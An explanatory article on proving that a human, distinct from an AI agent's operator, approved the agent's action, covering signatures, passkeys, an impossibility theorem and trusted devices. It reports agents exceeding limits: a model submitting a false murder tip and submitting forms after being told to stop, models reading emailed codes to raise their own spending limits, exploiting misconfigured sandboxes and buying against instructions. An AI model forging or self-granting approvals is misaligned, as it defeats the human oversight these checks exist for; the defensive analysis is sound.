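# Distinguishing a human approver from an AI agent's operator: identity verification in human oversight

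## What an approval of an AI agent's action can and cannot prove

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, usually with a large language model making the choices. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity for autonomous decisions and for "taking action with limited human supervision". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that arranges a holiday. The agent may browse for recommendations, search for flights and write to the airline, and with access to a credit card it can also buy the ticket.

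Many developers make an agent stop and wait for a person's consent before actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions. This is called keeping a human in the loop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys security mechanisms for agents, and run-time approval is the only category in the survey that pauses the agent so that a human can decide. The simplest products let the person allow or deny the action, while others add intermediate options such as a warning or a further identity check.

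OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software, describes how an agent's run pauses for approval. When the model calls a tool that requires approval, such as one that cancels a customer's order, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. It then returns a list of pending actions and a saved state of the run. The developer's application approves or rejects each action, and the run resumes from the saved state, which may be much later if the review takes time.

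Four parties are involved when an agent pauses for approval. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures the agent and can instruct it. The approver is the person who must consent before the action goes ahead. The relying service, such as a bank or a code host, receives the approval and carries out the action. The fourth party is anyone the action affects, who may never learn that an agent was involved.

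*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) is a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It uses "EP Operator" for the party that runs the approval software, routes requests to approvers and keeps the log. Below, "operator" always means the party behind the agent. The two may be the same company, and that overlap causes much of the trouble with approval records.

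### When a second person is needed

Suppose the owner of a small property-management company deploys an agent to pay the company's bills. The agent can prepare transfers from a bank account that also holds tenants' deposits. For any transfer above 10,000 dollars, the bank requires a second person to consent through a separate account. The owner opened that account in the bookkeeper's name, keeps the password and registered a phone that only the owner carries. When the agent prepares a transfer of 40,000 dollars, the owner reads the details on that phone and approves it. The bank's records now show a request from the agent and a consent from the bookkeeper, although the bookkeeper knew about neither.

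How much this matters depends on whom the approval step protects. If all the money in the account belonged to the owner, the step would protect the owner from the agent's errors, such as misreading an invoice or obeying instructions that a stranger had hidden in an email (an attack called prompt injection). The owner's own consent is enough for that, so approving through a second account the owner controls would be unnecessary but harmless.

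The tenants' deposits are different because the tenants need protection from the owner as well as from the agent. An owner who wants to misuse the deposits will approve the transfer every time they are asked. The same reasoning applies to an agent that adjusts the pumps at a water plant, where a mistake could harm the people who drink the water, and to actions that legally require two people. The boundary is not always clear, since a company with a single owner may still owe money to suppliers, who have some interest in where its cash goes.

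So a relying service has to decide whose consent it needs before it can check whether it has it. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026), another proposal to the IETF, would let a service halt a specific operation until it has confirmation from a human user, from the resource owner or from an authority within an organisation. The user and the resource owner are the same person for the owner's private savings but not for the deposits, so the user's confirmation of an operation on the deposits doesn't show that the tenants consented.

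### Five claims in one approval

An entry reading "approved" could support any of five claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

*Presence* is the claim that a human, not software, gave the approval. This claim can be false without anyone intending to deceive. OpenAI's guide allows "a person or policy" to decide on a pending action, and its sample code approves every pending action without consulting anyone. The code is a demonstration, not deployment advice, but a careful reviewer clicking a button could trigger the same function call.

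*Identity* is the claim that a particular person performed the act. Suppose the staff of an office approve payments by touching a small security device kept in an unlocked drawer. Each touch comes from a person, so presence holds, but nobody can tell afterwards which person it was. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) separate presence from identity in *I-HITL*, a formal study of human approval. They point out that a service with many users needs to know that a specific person approved an action, and that a person can always hand an enrolled device to someone else. In their view, only a biometric check at every approval would prevent that, and they leave the problem outside their model.

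*Binding* is the link between an approval and the one exact action that the approver was looking at. Say the real bookkeeper, whose fingerprint the bank has verified, reads a request to pay a plumber 900 dollars and agrees to it. Meanwhile compromised software on the laptop has sent the bank a request for 40,000 dollars to a different account. The right person has consented to the wrong transfer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Wang on this failure, under the name "approval laundering". Breckenridge and colleagues turn its absence into a definition. Let m be an action, π a proof of approval and vk the key with which the service checks proofs. A system is approval-binding if, whatever the agent does,

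Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 implies Approved(m) = 1,

where Approved(m) = 1 means that the human received a request for m itself and agreed to it. An agent that collects a hundred honest approvals of small payments still cannot assemble from them a valid proof for a large one.

*Distinctness* is the claim that approver and operator are different people. The property company's 40,000-dollar transfer satisfies presence and binding, since a living person read the exact transfer and approved it. It fails distinctness, and it also fails identity because the record carries the bookkeeper's name. Better identity checks might not fix both failures. If the owner had opened the second account under the owner's own name and registered the agent in the company's name, every entry in the bank's files would be correct, but someone would still have to check whether the approver was also the person who controls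 the agent. Schrock's protocol forbids whoever initiates an action from approving it, but Schrock concedes that this does not stop one human who controls several enrolled identities.

*Independence* is the claim that the operator does not control the approver, who can refuse without penalty. If the owner now gives the bookkeeper the account, the password and a phone, two people take part in every large transfer. But the bookkeeper is not independent if the owner pays their salary and has made clear that refusing a transfer will count against them at the end of the year. Schrock lists both collusion and coercion among the things that a rule against self-approval cannot defeat. At most, the rule can leave a record of who signed.

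The claims do not strictly build on one another. An outside auditor with nothing to fear from the owner might approve on a hacked laptop, which gives independence without binding. All five claims can also hold for an approval given without thought. Breckenridge and colleagues set aside the question of whether people engage with requests or rubber-stamp them. Even attention may not be enough, because the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out. A transfer of 9,000 dollars looks ordinary to an approver who does not know that the agent has already made four like it that day.

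### Hashes, signatures, passkeys and attestation

Most proposals for stronger approvals use the same few tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, and in practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same result. Changing one digit of a payment produces a completely different hash, so a hash can stand in for an exact text.

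A digital signature depends on a pair of matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. The signer's device uses the private key to compute a signature from a hash. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits that hash, but nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key.

Schrock shows both at work on a wire transfer of 2.4 million dollars:

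1. The approval software writes the transfer out in a fixed format, with the amount, the currency, the beneficiary's account, the agent that proposed it and the policy that applies, and computes a hash of the text.
2. It puts this hash into a second document, along with the approver's identifier, a random number that guards against reuse and an expiry time fifteen minutes away.
3. The approver's private key signs the hash of the second document. The policy in the example demands two approvers, each of whom signs a separate document for the same transfer.
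4. Before paying, the bank recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures. If someone has altered the amount or the beneficiary in the meantime, the values no longer match and the bank refuses.

Even when everything matches, Schrock treats the result as evidence for the bank's decision, since a local confirmation is not itself an authorization.

A person's device handles such keys for them. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or small USB device creates for one website or service and stores for its user. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard *Web Authentication* (2026) specifies how passkeys work. When someone signs in, the service sends a fresh random value called a challenge. The authenticator, which is the device or program that holds the private key, asks for a gesture, either a simple touch or a PIN or fingerprint check. It then signs the challenge, and the service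 checks the signature against the public key it stored at registration. Schrock's design replaces the random challenge with the hash of the approval document, so the gesture approves one particular payment instead of signing the person in to a website.

The service still cannot tell from a signature where the private key is. The key could be in a sealed chip or in a file that the agent can copy, and W3C permits software-only authenticators. Attestation is signed evidence from a manufacturer or platform about where a key is held and what may use it. Usually, the device uses a second key, supplied by its manufacturer, to sign the user's new public key at registration. The service checks that signature against a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. Breckenridge and colleagues use attestation to confirm that the device itself generated the key and to determine whether the user can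 extract it.

With careful design, these tools can give good evidence of binding and reasonable evidence of presence. They do much less for identity, because a signature identifies a key. W3C treats people who share an authenticator as the same user. Linking a key to a person requires identity proofing, in which someone checks that an account or key belongs to a particular real person and vouches for the result. Schrock's proposal shows the difficulty. Its July 2026 revision described a receipt that ties a "named, accountable human approver" to an action. By August, the receipt tied "an enrolled approver key" to the action, and whoever maintains the directory of approvers had to link the key to a person.

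The property company could pass every one of these checks even though the owner is the only person involved. The owner's phone has a genuine chip, the attestation is valid, and the signature covers a payment of exactly 40,000 dollars to that beneficiary.

Identifying the agent doesn't help much either. South and colleagues propose that users sign a credential for each agent, so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for, and what it may do. The bank could learn from such a credential that the agent works for the owner, but a test of distinctness also requires knowing who holds the second account. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to bind an agent's identity to a human's for approvals of this kind, and how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorization.

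### Five views on verifying approvers

Researchers and standards writers have given different answers, partly because they worry about different claims. The first view is that people should approve actions on a trusted device outside the agent's control, which can show the request and sign the approval, because an agent may be able to forge whatever happens on its own machine. The second is that the service should name each approver and reject any approval from the party that started the action, a rule auditors call separation of duties. The third is that an approval should come with proof that the approver and operator are two people, without revealing who either of them is. One way to do this is with personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person and which each issuer gives to a person only once. The fourth is that independence depends on who appoints, pays and instructs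 the approver, so no device or credential can provide it. The fifth is that human approval is too weak to rely on so heavily, and that safety should depend more on limiting what an agent can do.

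## Why a click does not show that a person was present

Presence is the most basic of the five claims, and many products rely on a click to establish it. A box shows the details of an action, someone presses a button, and a new line appears in a log. But a chain of software separates the physical press from the service that relies on it.

### From a finger to a log entry

Suppose that the bookkeeper at the property company really does hold the second account, and approves a transfer in a web browser on an office computer. Several things happen in under a second:

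1. The bookkeeper presses the mouse button, and the mouse sends a short signal to the computer.
2. The operating system reads the signal, works out which window is under the pointer and passes the browser an event, which is a small record of what happened and where.
3. The browser matches the position to the "Approve" button and runs the code that the bank attached to that button.
4. The code writes a request that names the transfer and the decision. The browser adds a cookie, a string that the bank issued when the bookkeeper signed in, and sends everything over an encrypted connection.
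5. The bank's server looks up the cookie, finds an open session in the bookkeeper's name and logs an approval, with the time and the network address of the computer.

The finger is involved only in the first step. The bank receives a piece of text with a valid cookie, and it would receive the same text if a program on the computer had started the chain at the second, third or fourth step. Many legitimate programs do this, such as voice-control software that clicks for people who cannot use a mouse, and scripts that web developers use to test their sites. Encryption doesn't help the bank tell the difference, because it protects the message between the browser and the bank, and the program is on the browser's side of the connection.

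An AI agent that works through a browser does its job by clicking and typing, so a click does not show that a person was present. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that browsers also stay signed in to many services at once. If a bank emails a bookkeeper a code to confirm a transfer, an agent in the same browser may be able to open the inbox and read the code.

The chain is shorter still when the approval step is part of the agent's own software, as in the OpenAI guide's paused runs. There the approval is only a signal from other code on the same computer. Other programs on the machine can keep running while the model is paused, and Breckenridge and colleagues note that one of them could supply the approval. In their tests, models sometimes completed an approval step that the service intended for the user.

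In an ordinary office, a person probably did click the button for nearly every approval in the log. The bank's difficulty is that the exceptions look the same as the rest.

### Why a better dialog cannot fix the problem

Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no dialog design can guarantee that a person was present if the agent controls the machine. This includes dialogs that add a second confirmation box or require the user to type out a sentence.

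The model has three parties: a human, a service, and a platform, which is the computer where the agent runs. In this arrangement, called the plain topology, every message between the human and the service passes through the platform, and the agent controls the platform completely. A protocol has an enrolment stage, which gives the service its key vk, and an approval stage, which gives the service a proof π for an action m.

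The protocol should be complete and approval-binding. It is complete if the service accepts, so Verify(vk, m, π) = 1, whenever everyone follows the rules, nobody interferes and the human agrees to m. Completeness rules out a protocol that is safe only because it rejects everything. The protocol is approval-binding if the service accepts a proof for m only when the human agreed to m. In the plain topology, no complete protocol is approval-binding (Theorem 4 of the paper).

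The proof adapts earlier impossibility results by Basin and colleagues, and its idea is short:

1. Take any complete protocol. There must be some set of replies from a willing human that leads the service to accept m.
2. The human starts with no secret knowledge, and everything the human learns later arrives through the platform. The agent has therefore seen everything that the human has seen.
3. In the model, the human's replies depend only on those incoming messages and on one decision, yes or no. The agent can run its own copy of the human's part of the protocol, feed it the same messages and set the decision to yes.
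4. The agent sends the copy's replies to the service along the route that the human's replies would have taken. Meanwhile the real human has agreed to nothing.
5. The service now holds exactly what it would have received from a willing human. Because the protocol is complete, the service accepts. So Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 although Approved(m) = 0, and approval-binding fails.

Stronger cryptography would not change the result, because the theorem already holds for an agent that can't forge a signature or guess a secret value. It holds even for a hypothetical human who could compute digital signatures mentally, because the service would have to learn that person's public key through the agent's machine, and the agent could substitute its own.

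The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the human and the service share no secret at the start. If the bookkeeper had agreed a password with the bank at a branch, the theorem would not apply directly, and Breckenridge and colleagues count a bank branch as one possible trusted party outside the agent's reach. But an ordinary password would not help for long. Once the bookkeeper types it, the computer has it too, and compromised software could immediately attach it to a different transfer.

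The theorem's other assumption is that the agent has complete control of the machine. Breckenridge and colleagues call this a strong threat model and defend it because people are building agents into every kind of computing platform. Most agents today control much less, and the theorem does not predict how often an agent will fake an approval. It does show that a second box, a countdown or a typed phrase cannot guarantee that a person gave the approval, since each only adds messages through the same computer. A guarantee requires a route between the person and the service that the agent cannot operate, usually through a separate device that meets certain conditions.

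### A proposed rule for confirmations inside an agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position through practical standards work. It proposes best practices for agents that use OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to a person's accounts. An authorization server checks what the user has agreed to and issues a token, which the software presents to the service it is accessing.

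Kasselman and colleagues, including engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta, write that confirmations inside an agent's own software "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie the confirmation to a grant from the authorization server. One method they recommend is for the server to contact the user separately, for example through a phone app notification. The user answers there, and the agent never handles the user's password or keys.

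For the property company, this would mean that the bank does not act on a "yes" in the agent's window until the bank's own authorization server has an answer and has issued a token. An agent that has gone wrong may not obey a rule in a standards document, so the service has to enforce the rule by refusing any request without the token.

The rule is an improvement because it moves the decision to a server that does not rely on the agent's own report, but it doesn't establish that a person answered. If the phone's notifications also appear on the office computer, and the user can answer them there, the agent may be able to answer them too. The log may not show who answered. The minimum contents that Kasselman and colleagues list for every audit record include the agent's identifier, the user it acts for, the action, the decision and the time, but not how the user gave the confirmation.

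The July 2026 draft also acknowledges a gap in the notification method. The existing protocol assumes that the software asks for consent when it starts a request, so it works poorly when the need for consent arises partway through a task. The details may change. An IETF working group on identity for software adopted the draft, and by September a version under the group's own name, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it. Adoption makes the draft a starting point for the group's work, not an internet standard.

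### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late in the evening of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent a message about a case to a website that collects tips on unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and invited the police to get in touch. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives the text.

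Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect to match, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

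The website marked the tip as spam, and officials did not explain why. On 7 October, 81 days later, the police department learned that software had written the tip, and only because Anthropic told them. Staff then searched the site's records and found the tip. Anthropic did not notice until 28 September, although it was running the model and had the transcript.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Search Engine Journal describes another case from the report that is closer to an approval step. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Anyone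 looking at those submissions would naturally assume that a person had decided to send them.

The case involved a tip form rather than an approval step. The form was anonymous by design and asked for no evidence that the sender was human, so the case can't show that a bank's approval dialog would fail in the same way. It does show that a recipient can tell little about the sender from a completed form. The police also had a safeguard that services relying on approvals often lack. A police spokesperson told PhillyVoice, in *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), that staff review every tip before anyone follows it up and treat it as a lead to assess. By contrast, a bank typically makes the transfer when it receives a valid approval.

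### Tests meant to tell people from software

Websites have tried for years to keep programs out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. A service could put one in front of the approve button. How much evidence this would add that a person was present depends on how often people and agents pass.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (May 2025) compared people with agents built on the leading models of the time. The test left out distorted text and static pictures because simple programs could already solve those. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, and every agent fell far short of that on its first attempt. *AgentBay* (December 2025), which describes a system for running web agents, reports that its agent succeeded in 64% of its attempts at CAPTCHAs. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (March 2026) gives success rates of 56.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.9% for Google's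 Gemini 3 Flash. After the researchers trained a smaller model for these puzzles, its success rate rose from 39.3% to 84.2%.

The tests used different puzzles, so the numbers do not trace a single trend, and newer models have since replaced most of those involved. They are still good enough for a rough calculation. Let h be the chance that a person passes the puzzle, a the chance that an agent passes, and p the service's estimate, before the puzzle, that a person is there. After a pass, the estimate becomes

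P(person | pass) = h·p / (h·p + a·(1 − p)).

Suppose the service starts with a 50% estimate that a person is present (p = 0.5), and people pass the puzzle 93.3% of the time (h = 0.933). If the agent passes as often as GPT-5.4 did, a correct answer raises the estimate to about 62%. If it passes as often as the specially trained model, the estimate rises to about 53%, so a correct answer is almost no evidence that a person was present.

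Retries make an agent more likely to pass. If attempts are independent, an agent that passes 56.8% of the time will pass at least once in three attempts about 92% of the time. Allowing only one attempt would turn away about one genuine person in fifteen.

CAPTCHAs can still be useful against someone trying to open thousands of fake accounts, because stopping even half of the attempts makes the abuse more expensive. That level of protection is not enough for an approval step, where a bank must correctly determine whether a person approved a single transfer of 40,000 dollars.

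Even if no software could solve a CAPTCHA, a solved one would not show that a person agreed to the payment that follows. *AgentBay* describes a system in which a person can take over an agent's session when the agent gets stuck, then hand it back. With this help, success rates rose above 95% in all three situations tested, and each intervention took a person 15 to 30 seconds on average. This is a sensible feature for a web agent, but a person who solves a puzzle for a stuck agent may not know that a payment follows.

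Attention checks and behavioural tests have similar trouble. An attention check is an instruction buried in a form, such as "choose the second option to show that you are reading". Survey designers use it to catch people who skim, but a language model can follow it as easily as any other instruction. Behavioural tests measure how the pointer moves or how long a user pauses between keystrokes. They may catch a crude script that jumps straight to the button, but code in the browser has to record this data and send it to the service, so a program that controls the computer can fake it. These tests may also reject people who use voice control or only a keyboard. Breckenridge and colleagues judge that traditional bot detection methods are becoming less effective against agents.

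### How courts have decided who clicked

Courts were settling disputes about electronic clicks long before AI agents existed. A California appeal court decided one well-known case, *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto Group*, in December 2014. Ernesto Ruiz, a service technician, had sued a car dealership over unpaid overtime and missed breaks. The dealership wanted to take the dispute to private arbitration and produced a 2011 electronic agreement with Ruiz's name on it. According to Midpage's case summary, *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto*, Ruiz did not recall signing the agreement and said he would not have signed such terms.

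California law attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was "the act of the person". A company can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure reliably identified the signer. The dealership's witness only asserted that Ruiz had signed, and the appeal court ruled against the dealership. *Tentative Ruling* (Lui, 2024), a trial court decision that relies on the case, quotes the appeal court's account of what was missing. The witness had not explained that only someone with Ruiz's "unique login ID and password" could have put his name there, or that the printed date and time were those of the signature.

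A California appeal court reached the opposite result in 2016 (Orrick, 2016). This employer explained its security procedures in detail. Only a person using the employee's credentials could have entered the name on the signature line, and the system had stamped the agreements with the date, time and a network address. The court contrasted this with the thin evidence in *Ruiz* and accepted the signatures.

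Lawyers have disagreed about how demanding these rulings are. Cascino (2014) wrote that employers now needed strict proof of who signed, but Seyfarth's *Electronic Agreement to Arbitrate Bytes Employer* (2015) called *Ruiz* "hardly a harbinger of doom" for electronic agreements. Later disputes suggest that the proof can be hard to gather. Slater's *Another Blow to E-Signed Arbitration Agreements in California* argues that the standard has become harder to meet over the years, and discusses *Garcia v. Stoneledge Furniture*, which concerned an agreement in a company's online system for new employees.

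These courts were asking which person had signed, and a private password was good evidence because it pointed to one person. An agent weakens that inference. If the bookkeeper stays signed in to the bank and an agent using the same browser presses "Approve", the bank will record the bookkeeper's credentials, the right date and time, and the office's usual network address. The bank would then have all the evidence that satisfied the court in 2016, even if the bookkeeper was not in the building.

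A court could look further by hearing from the bookkeeper or examining the computer to find out whether an agent was running at the time. It also needs less certainty than the theorem addresses, because in a civil case the party relying on a signature only has to show that it is more likely than not genuine. So a click might be enough to win a lawsuit and still be a poor reason to release 40,000 dollars. The court has months to consider the question and can order repayment, while the bank has to decide before the money leaves.

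A person may also be legally responsible for an approval without having been present. If the bookkeeper had knowingly let an agent sign, a court might well hold the bookkeeper responsible for the transfer, even though no person would have looked at it before it went through.

### Keeping the agent away from the dialog

Many developers would reply that their agent can't reach the approve button. They run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses it can use, and they withhold any permission its task does not require. If no software can press the button, a press is good evidence that a person was present.

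This is true of many systems, and Breckenridge and colleagues accept that such defences are often effective. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* provides some further evidence. The company used automated monitors to search the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for escapes. Among evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden systems outside. However, staff had set up some sandboxes wrongly, and models had used those mistakes, though no outside system was compromised as a result. If a company with Anthropic's expertise makes such mistakes, a small property business that installs an agent on an office computer will probably make more.

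A sandbox also has to block the right things. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police used a web form, and its task already gave it access to the web, so it had nothing to escape. Kasselman and colleagues would deny the language model access to credentials, which would stop it from copying the bookkeeper's password or cookie. But an agent in a signed-in browser doesn't need to read the cookie, because the browser attaches it to every request.

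People often install a personal agent so that it can use their email, browser and payment accounts, and many approval steps depend on those same channels. Shutting the agent out of all of them makes it safer, but it can then do much less for the user.

A well-built sandbox may be enough to protect the owner's private savings. The tenants' deposits are harder to protect because the bank cannot see the sandbox and receives the same message from a carefully isolated agent as from one with full access to the computer. The owner decides whether the agent is isolated, but the second approval is supposed to be a check on the owner. Breckenridge and colleagues report that banks, unable to tell authorised agents from rogue ones, have begun to block agents outright or give them read-only access to account information.

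## First view: approve on a device the agent cannot operate

An agent that controls the office computer can fake any approval that passes through it. Supporters of the first view therefore want the bookkeeper to approve on a separate device, such as a phone or a token with its own screen. The device shows the transfer and signs the approval with a key that the agent cannot use.

Breckenridge and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. The usual alternative is to tell users to keep their agents away from the approval channel, but they doubt that users will do so. For example, the payments company Circle requires a code, emailed to the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet, to raise an agent's spending limit. Nine of the ten models in their tests read the code and raised their own limit at least once, with no attacker involved. Circle now warns customers not to give an agent unrestricted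 access to that inbox, but even a careful customer may leave a saved password or a signed-in browser where the agent can use it. If the service accepts only signatures from a device the agent cannot operate, its safety no longer depends on how well each customer secures an inbox.

The idea predates AI agents. Engineers built separate signing devices for online banking because customers' home computers might contain malicious software. An agent that has taken over a computer is in much the same position as that software. The main new assumption is that an agent cannot physically press a button or touch a sensor.

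Standards groups have already built several parts of this approach, though each leaves something out. Passkeys keep the signing key inside an authenticator, payment rules tie an approval to one payment, and a protocol called CIBA sends the approval request to the user's phone.

### The two flags in a passkey signature

When someone uses a passkey, the authenticator signs a hash of data from the browser together with a short record of its own. According to W3C, this record is at least 37 bytes long. A hash of the website's name takes up 32 bytes, and a counter that helps detect copied keys takes up four. The remaining byte holds one-bit flags, two of which concern the person.

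The authenticator sets the first flag, *user present*, after a simple interaction, usually a touch. This is evidence that someone was at the device, but not of who it was.

The authenticator sets the second flag, *user verified*, only after checking a PIN, a password or a biometric such as a fingerprint. It does the check itself and sends the service only the result. The flag shows that whoever approved could unlock this authenticator, but it doesn't identify them.

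A service that wants user verification has to ask for it. The standard lets the service set verification to "required", "preferred" or "discouraged". The default is "preferred", which allows a signature even when the user verification flag is off. A bank that kept the default could release 40,000 dollars on a touch alone. The flags are also only as reliable as the device that sets them, so W3C directs services to use the authenticator's attestation to judge whether the user verification flag is genuine.

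Neither flag shows what the person saw. An authenticator with a screen may display the prompt itself, but otherwise the browser displays it. The browser sends the authenticator only a hash of its data, and a USB key cannot recover the payment details from it. An agent that controls the office computer can therefore display a payment of 900 dollars to the plumber while sending the key the hash for a transfer of 40,000 dollars. If the bookkeeper then uses a fingerprint reader on the key, both flags are on and the signature is valid for the larger transfer.

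W3C describes a passkey signature as an assertion that the user consented to a specific transaction, and it defines consent to include reading and understanding the prompt. If the key has no screen, that description is accurate only if the browser showed the right prompt.

### Binding an approval to one payment

European payment law has addressed this problem since before AI agents could make payments. The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets technical standards for secure payments, requires *dynamic linking*. When a customer makes an online payment, the bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, and changing either must invalidate it.

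A signature like the ones in Schrock's wire-transfer example can meet the second requirement but not the first, because making the customer aware of the payment requires a screen.

Amount and payee also don't cover many of the things agents do. Deleting a database involves neither, so to provide the same protection, a service's designers would have to decide which details of each action matter and include them all in both the prompt and the signature.

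Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the idea to purchases by agents. In the first version, from September 2025, a buyer who was present signed a "cart mandate" that fixed the items and the price. A buyer who would be absent signed an "intent mandate" that set conditions for the agent to follow later, so the signature showed approval of those conditions but not of the exact purchase.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) illustrates why such records are useful. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted an access token that the user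 approved weeks earlier and that doesn't include today's instruction.

Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn the request into a short list of limits, get the user's approval, and sign the list. The retailer would check the purchase against the list before accepting the order. AP2 supplies part of this, because its records can show the limits the user approved and the information each company received. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

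### Asking the person over a separate route

The OpenID Foundation's Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, is the notification method that Kasselman and colleagues recommend for agents. A typical approval runs as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request to the authorization server and identifies the user whose consent it needs.
2. The server returns a reference number to the software and contacts the user over a separate route, such as a push notification to a registered phone.
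3. The user approves or refuses on the phone.
4. The software uses the reference number to collect the result. If the user has agreed, the server issues an access token.

The server reaches the phone without going through the office computer, which is an advantage over a dialog in the agent's window. How well this ties the approval to a particular action depends on the text on the phone. CIBA lets the requesting software, which here belongs to the agent, supply a short message for the user. If the phone shows that message, the agent can misdescribe the transfer. A bank can avoid this by writing the text from the payment details it will execute.

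The approved details also have to stay unchanged inside the bank's own computers, where one program may pass a request to several others. Kasselman and colleagues suggest using transaction tokens here, which carry details such as the amount and expire quickly. A thief who copied a token from a log file could not use it for a different transaction or raise the amount. The tokens protect an approval only after the person has given it, so they don't help if a misleading prompt led the person to approve.

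CIBA does not specify what kind of phone the user has, whether the screen is trustworthy or who else can tap the button.

### What the device must be able to do

Breckenridge and colleagues worked out exactly what a trusted device needs. They classify each one-way channel between two parties by what the agent can do to it:

- On an *insecure* channel (ins), the agent can read, change and insert messages.
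- On an *authentic* channel (auth), it can read messages but cannot change or insert any.
- On a *confidential* channel (conf), it cannot read messages but can insert its own.
- A *secure* channel (sec) is both authentic and confidential.

The agent can delay or drop messages on all four, so no device can guarantee that an approval arrives.

Let H be the human, T the trusted device and S the service, and write ℓ(T→H) for the label on the channel from the device to the human. The agent's computer still sits between the human and the service. Theorem 7 of the paper states that a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if

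(i) ℓ(T→H) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(H→T) ∈ {auth, sec}, and

(ii) ℓ(S→T) ∈ {conf, sec} or ℓ(T→S) ∈ {auth, sec}.

The device must either show the human something that the agent cannot read or receive something from the human that the agent cannot fake. It must also either receive something from the service that the agent cannot read or send the service something that the agent cannot fake.

A device that lacks either channel fails. Without (i), the agent can read everything the device shows and answer in the human's place. Without (ii), the agent can impersonate the device by registering its own key with the bank and signing whatever it likes, without involving the real device.

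To show that the two conditions are enough, the paper gives working protocols. The device first registers. In the simpler version, it creates a key pair and sends the public key to the bank over an authentic channel, which in practice means with an attestation. The bookkeeper can then approve a transfer m in one of two ways.

*Approval by message* uses an authentic channel from the human to the device:

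1. The bank sends m, the transfer of 40,000 dollars, to the office computer, which shows it to the bookkeeper.
2. If the bookkeeper agrees, they enter m on the device.
3. The device signs m and returns the signature through the office computer.
4. The bank checks the signature against m and the registered key.

Suppose the agent changes the amount displayed in the first step to 900 dollars. The bookkeeper enters 900 dollars, the device signs that amount, and the signature fails when the bank checks it against 40,000 dollars.

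Few people would want to retype a whole payment on a small keypad. A button is enough if the device has a screen that the agent cannot alter, because the person can read the transfer there and press the button to approve it.

*Approval by code* uses a confidential channel from the device to the human:

1. The bank sends m to the device through the office computer.
2. The device picks a random code c, stores the pair (m, c), and shows both on a screen that the agent cannot read.
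3. If the bookkeeper agrees, they type m and c into the office computer, which forwards them to the device.
4. The device compares them with the stored pair. If they match, it signs m and the signature goes back to the bank.

Here the agent sees everything the bookkeeper types, which is harmless because the code works for only one transfer. The agent could request a code from the device for a fraudulent payment, but the code would appear only on the private screen, next to that payment's details. A bookkeeper who reads the screen would not copy it.

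An emailed code looks similar, but it has no private screen and often no link to a particular transfer.

### Comparing devices for an honest approver

Breckenridge and colleagues applied the theorem to devices available today. The comparison below assumes the approver is honest, follows the rules and keeps keys private. An approver who wants to hand the job of approving to the agent is a harder case. A display is "trusted" if the agent cannot put a false request on it, and an input is "trusted" if software cannot operate or imitate it.

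| Method | Display | Input | Key | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | Untrusted, and the agent may be able to read it | Untrusted, since the user types the code into the computer | None | No |
| Push-approval app (Duo Mobile, strictest settings) | Trusted, but other apps may read it | Trusted, if the service requires a fingerprint or face | No attestation for the service to check | No, fails (ii) |
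| Security key without a screen | None of its own, so the computer shows the request | Trusted touch | Attested | No, fails (i) |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Trusted and private | Trusted buttons or touchscreen | Attested | Yes |
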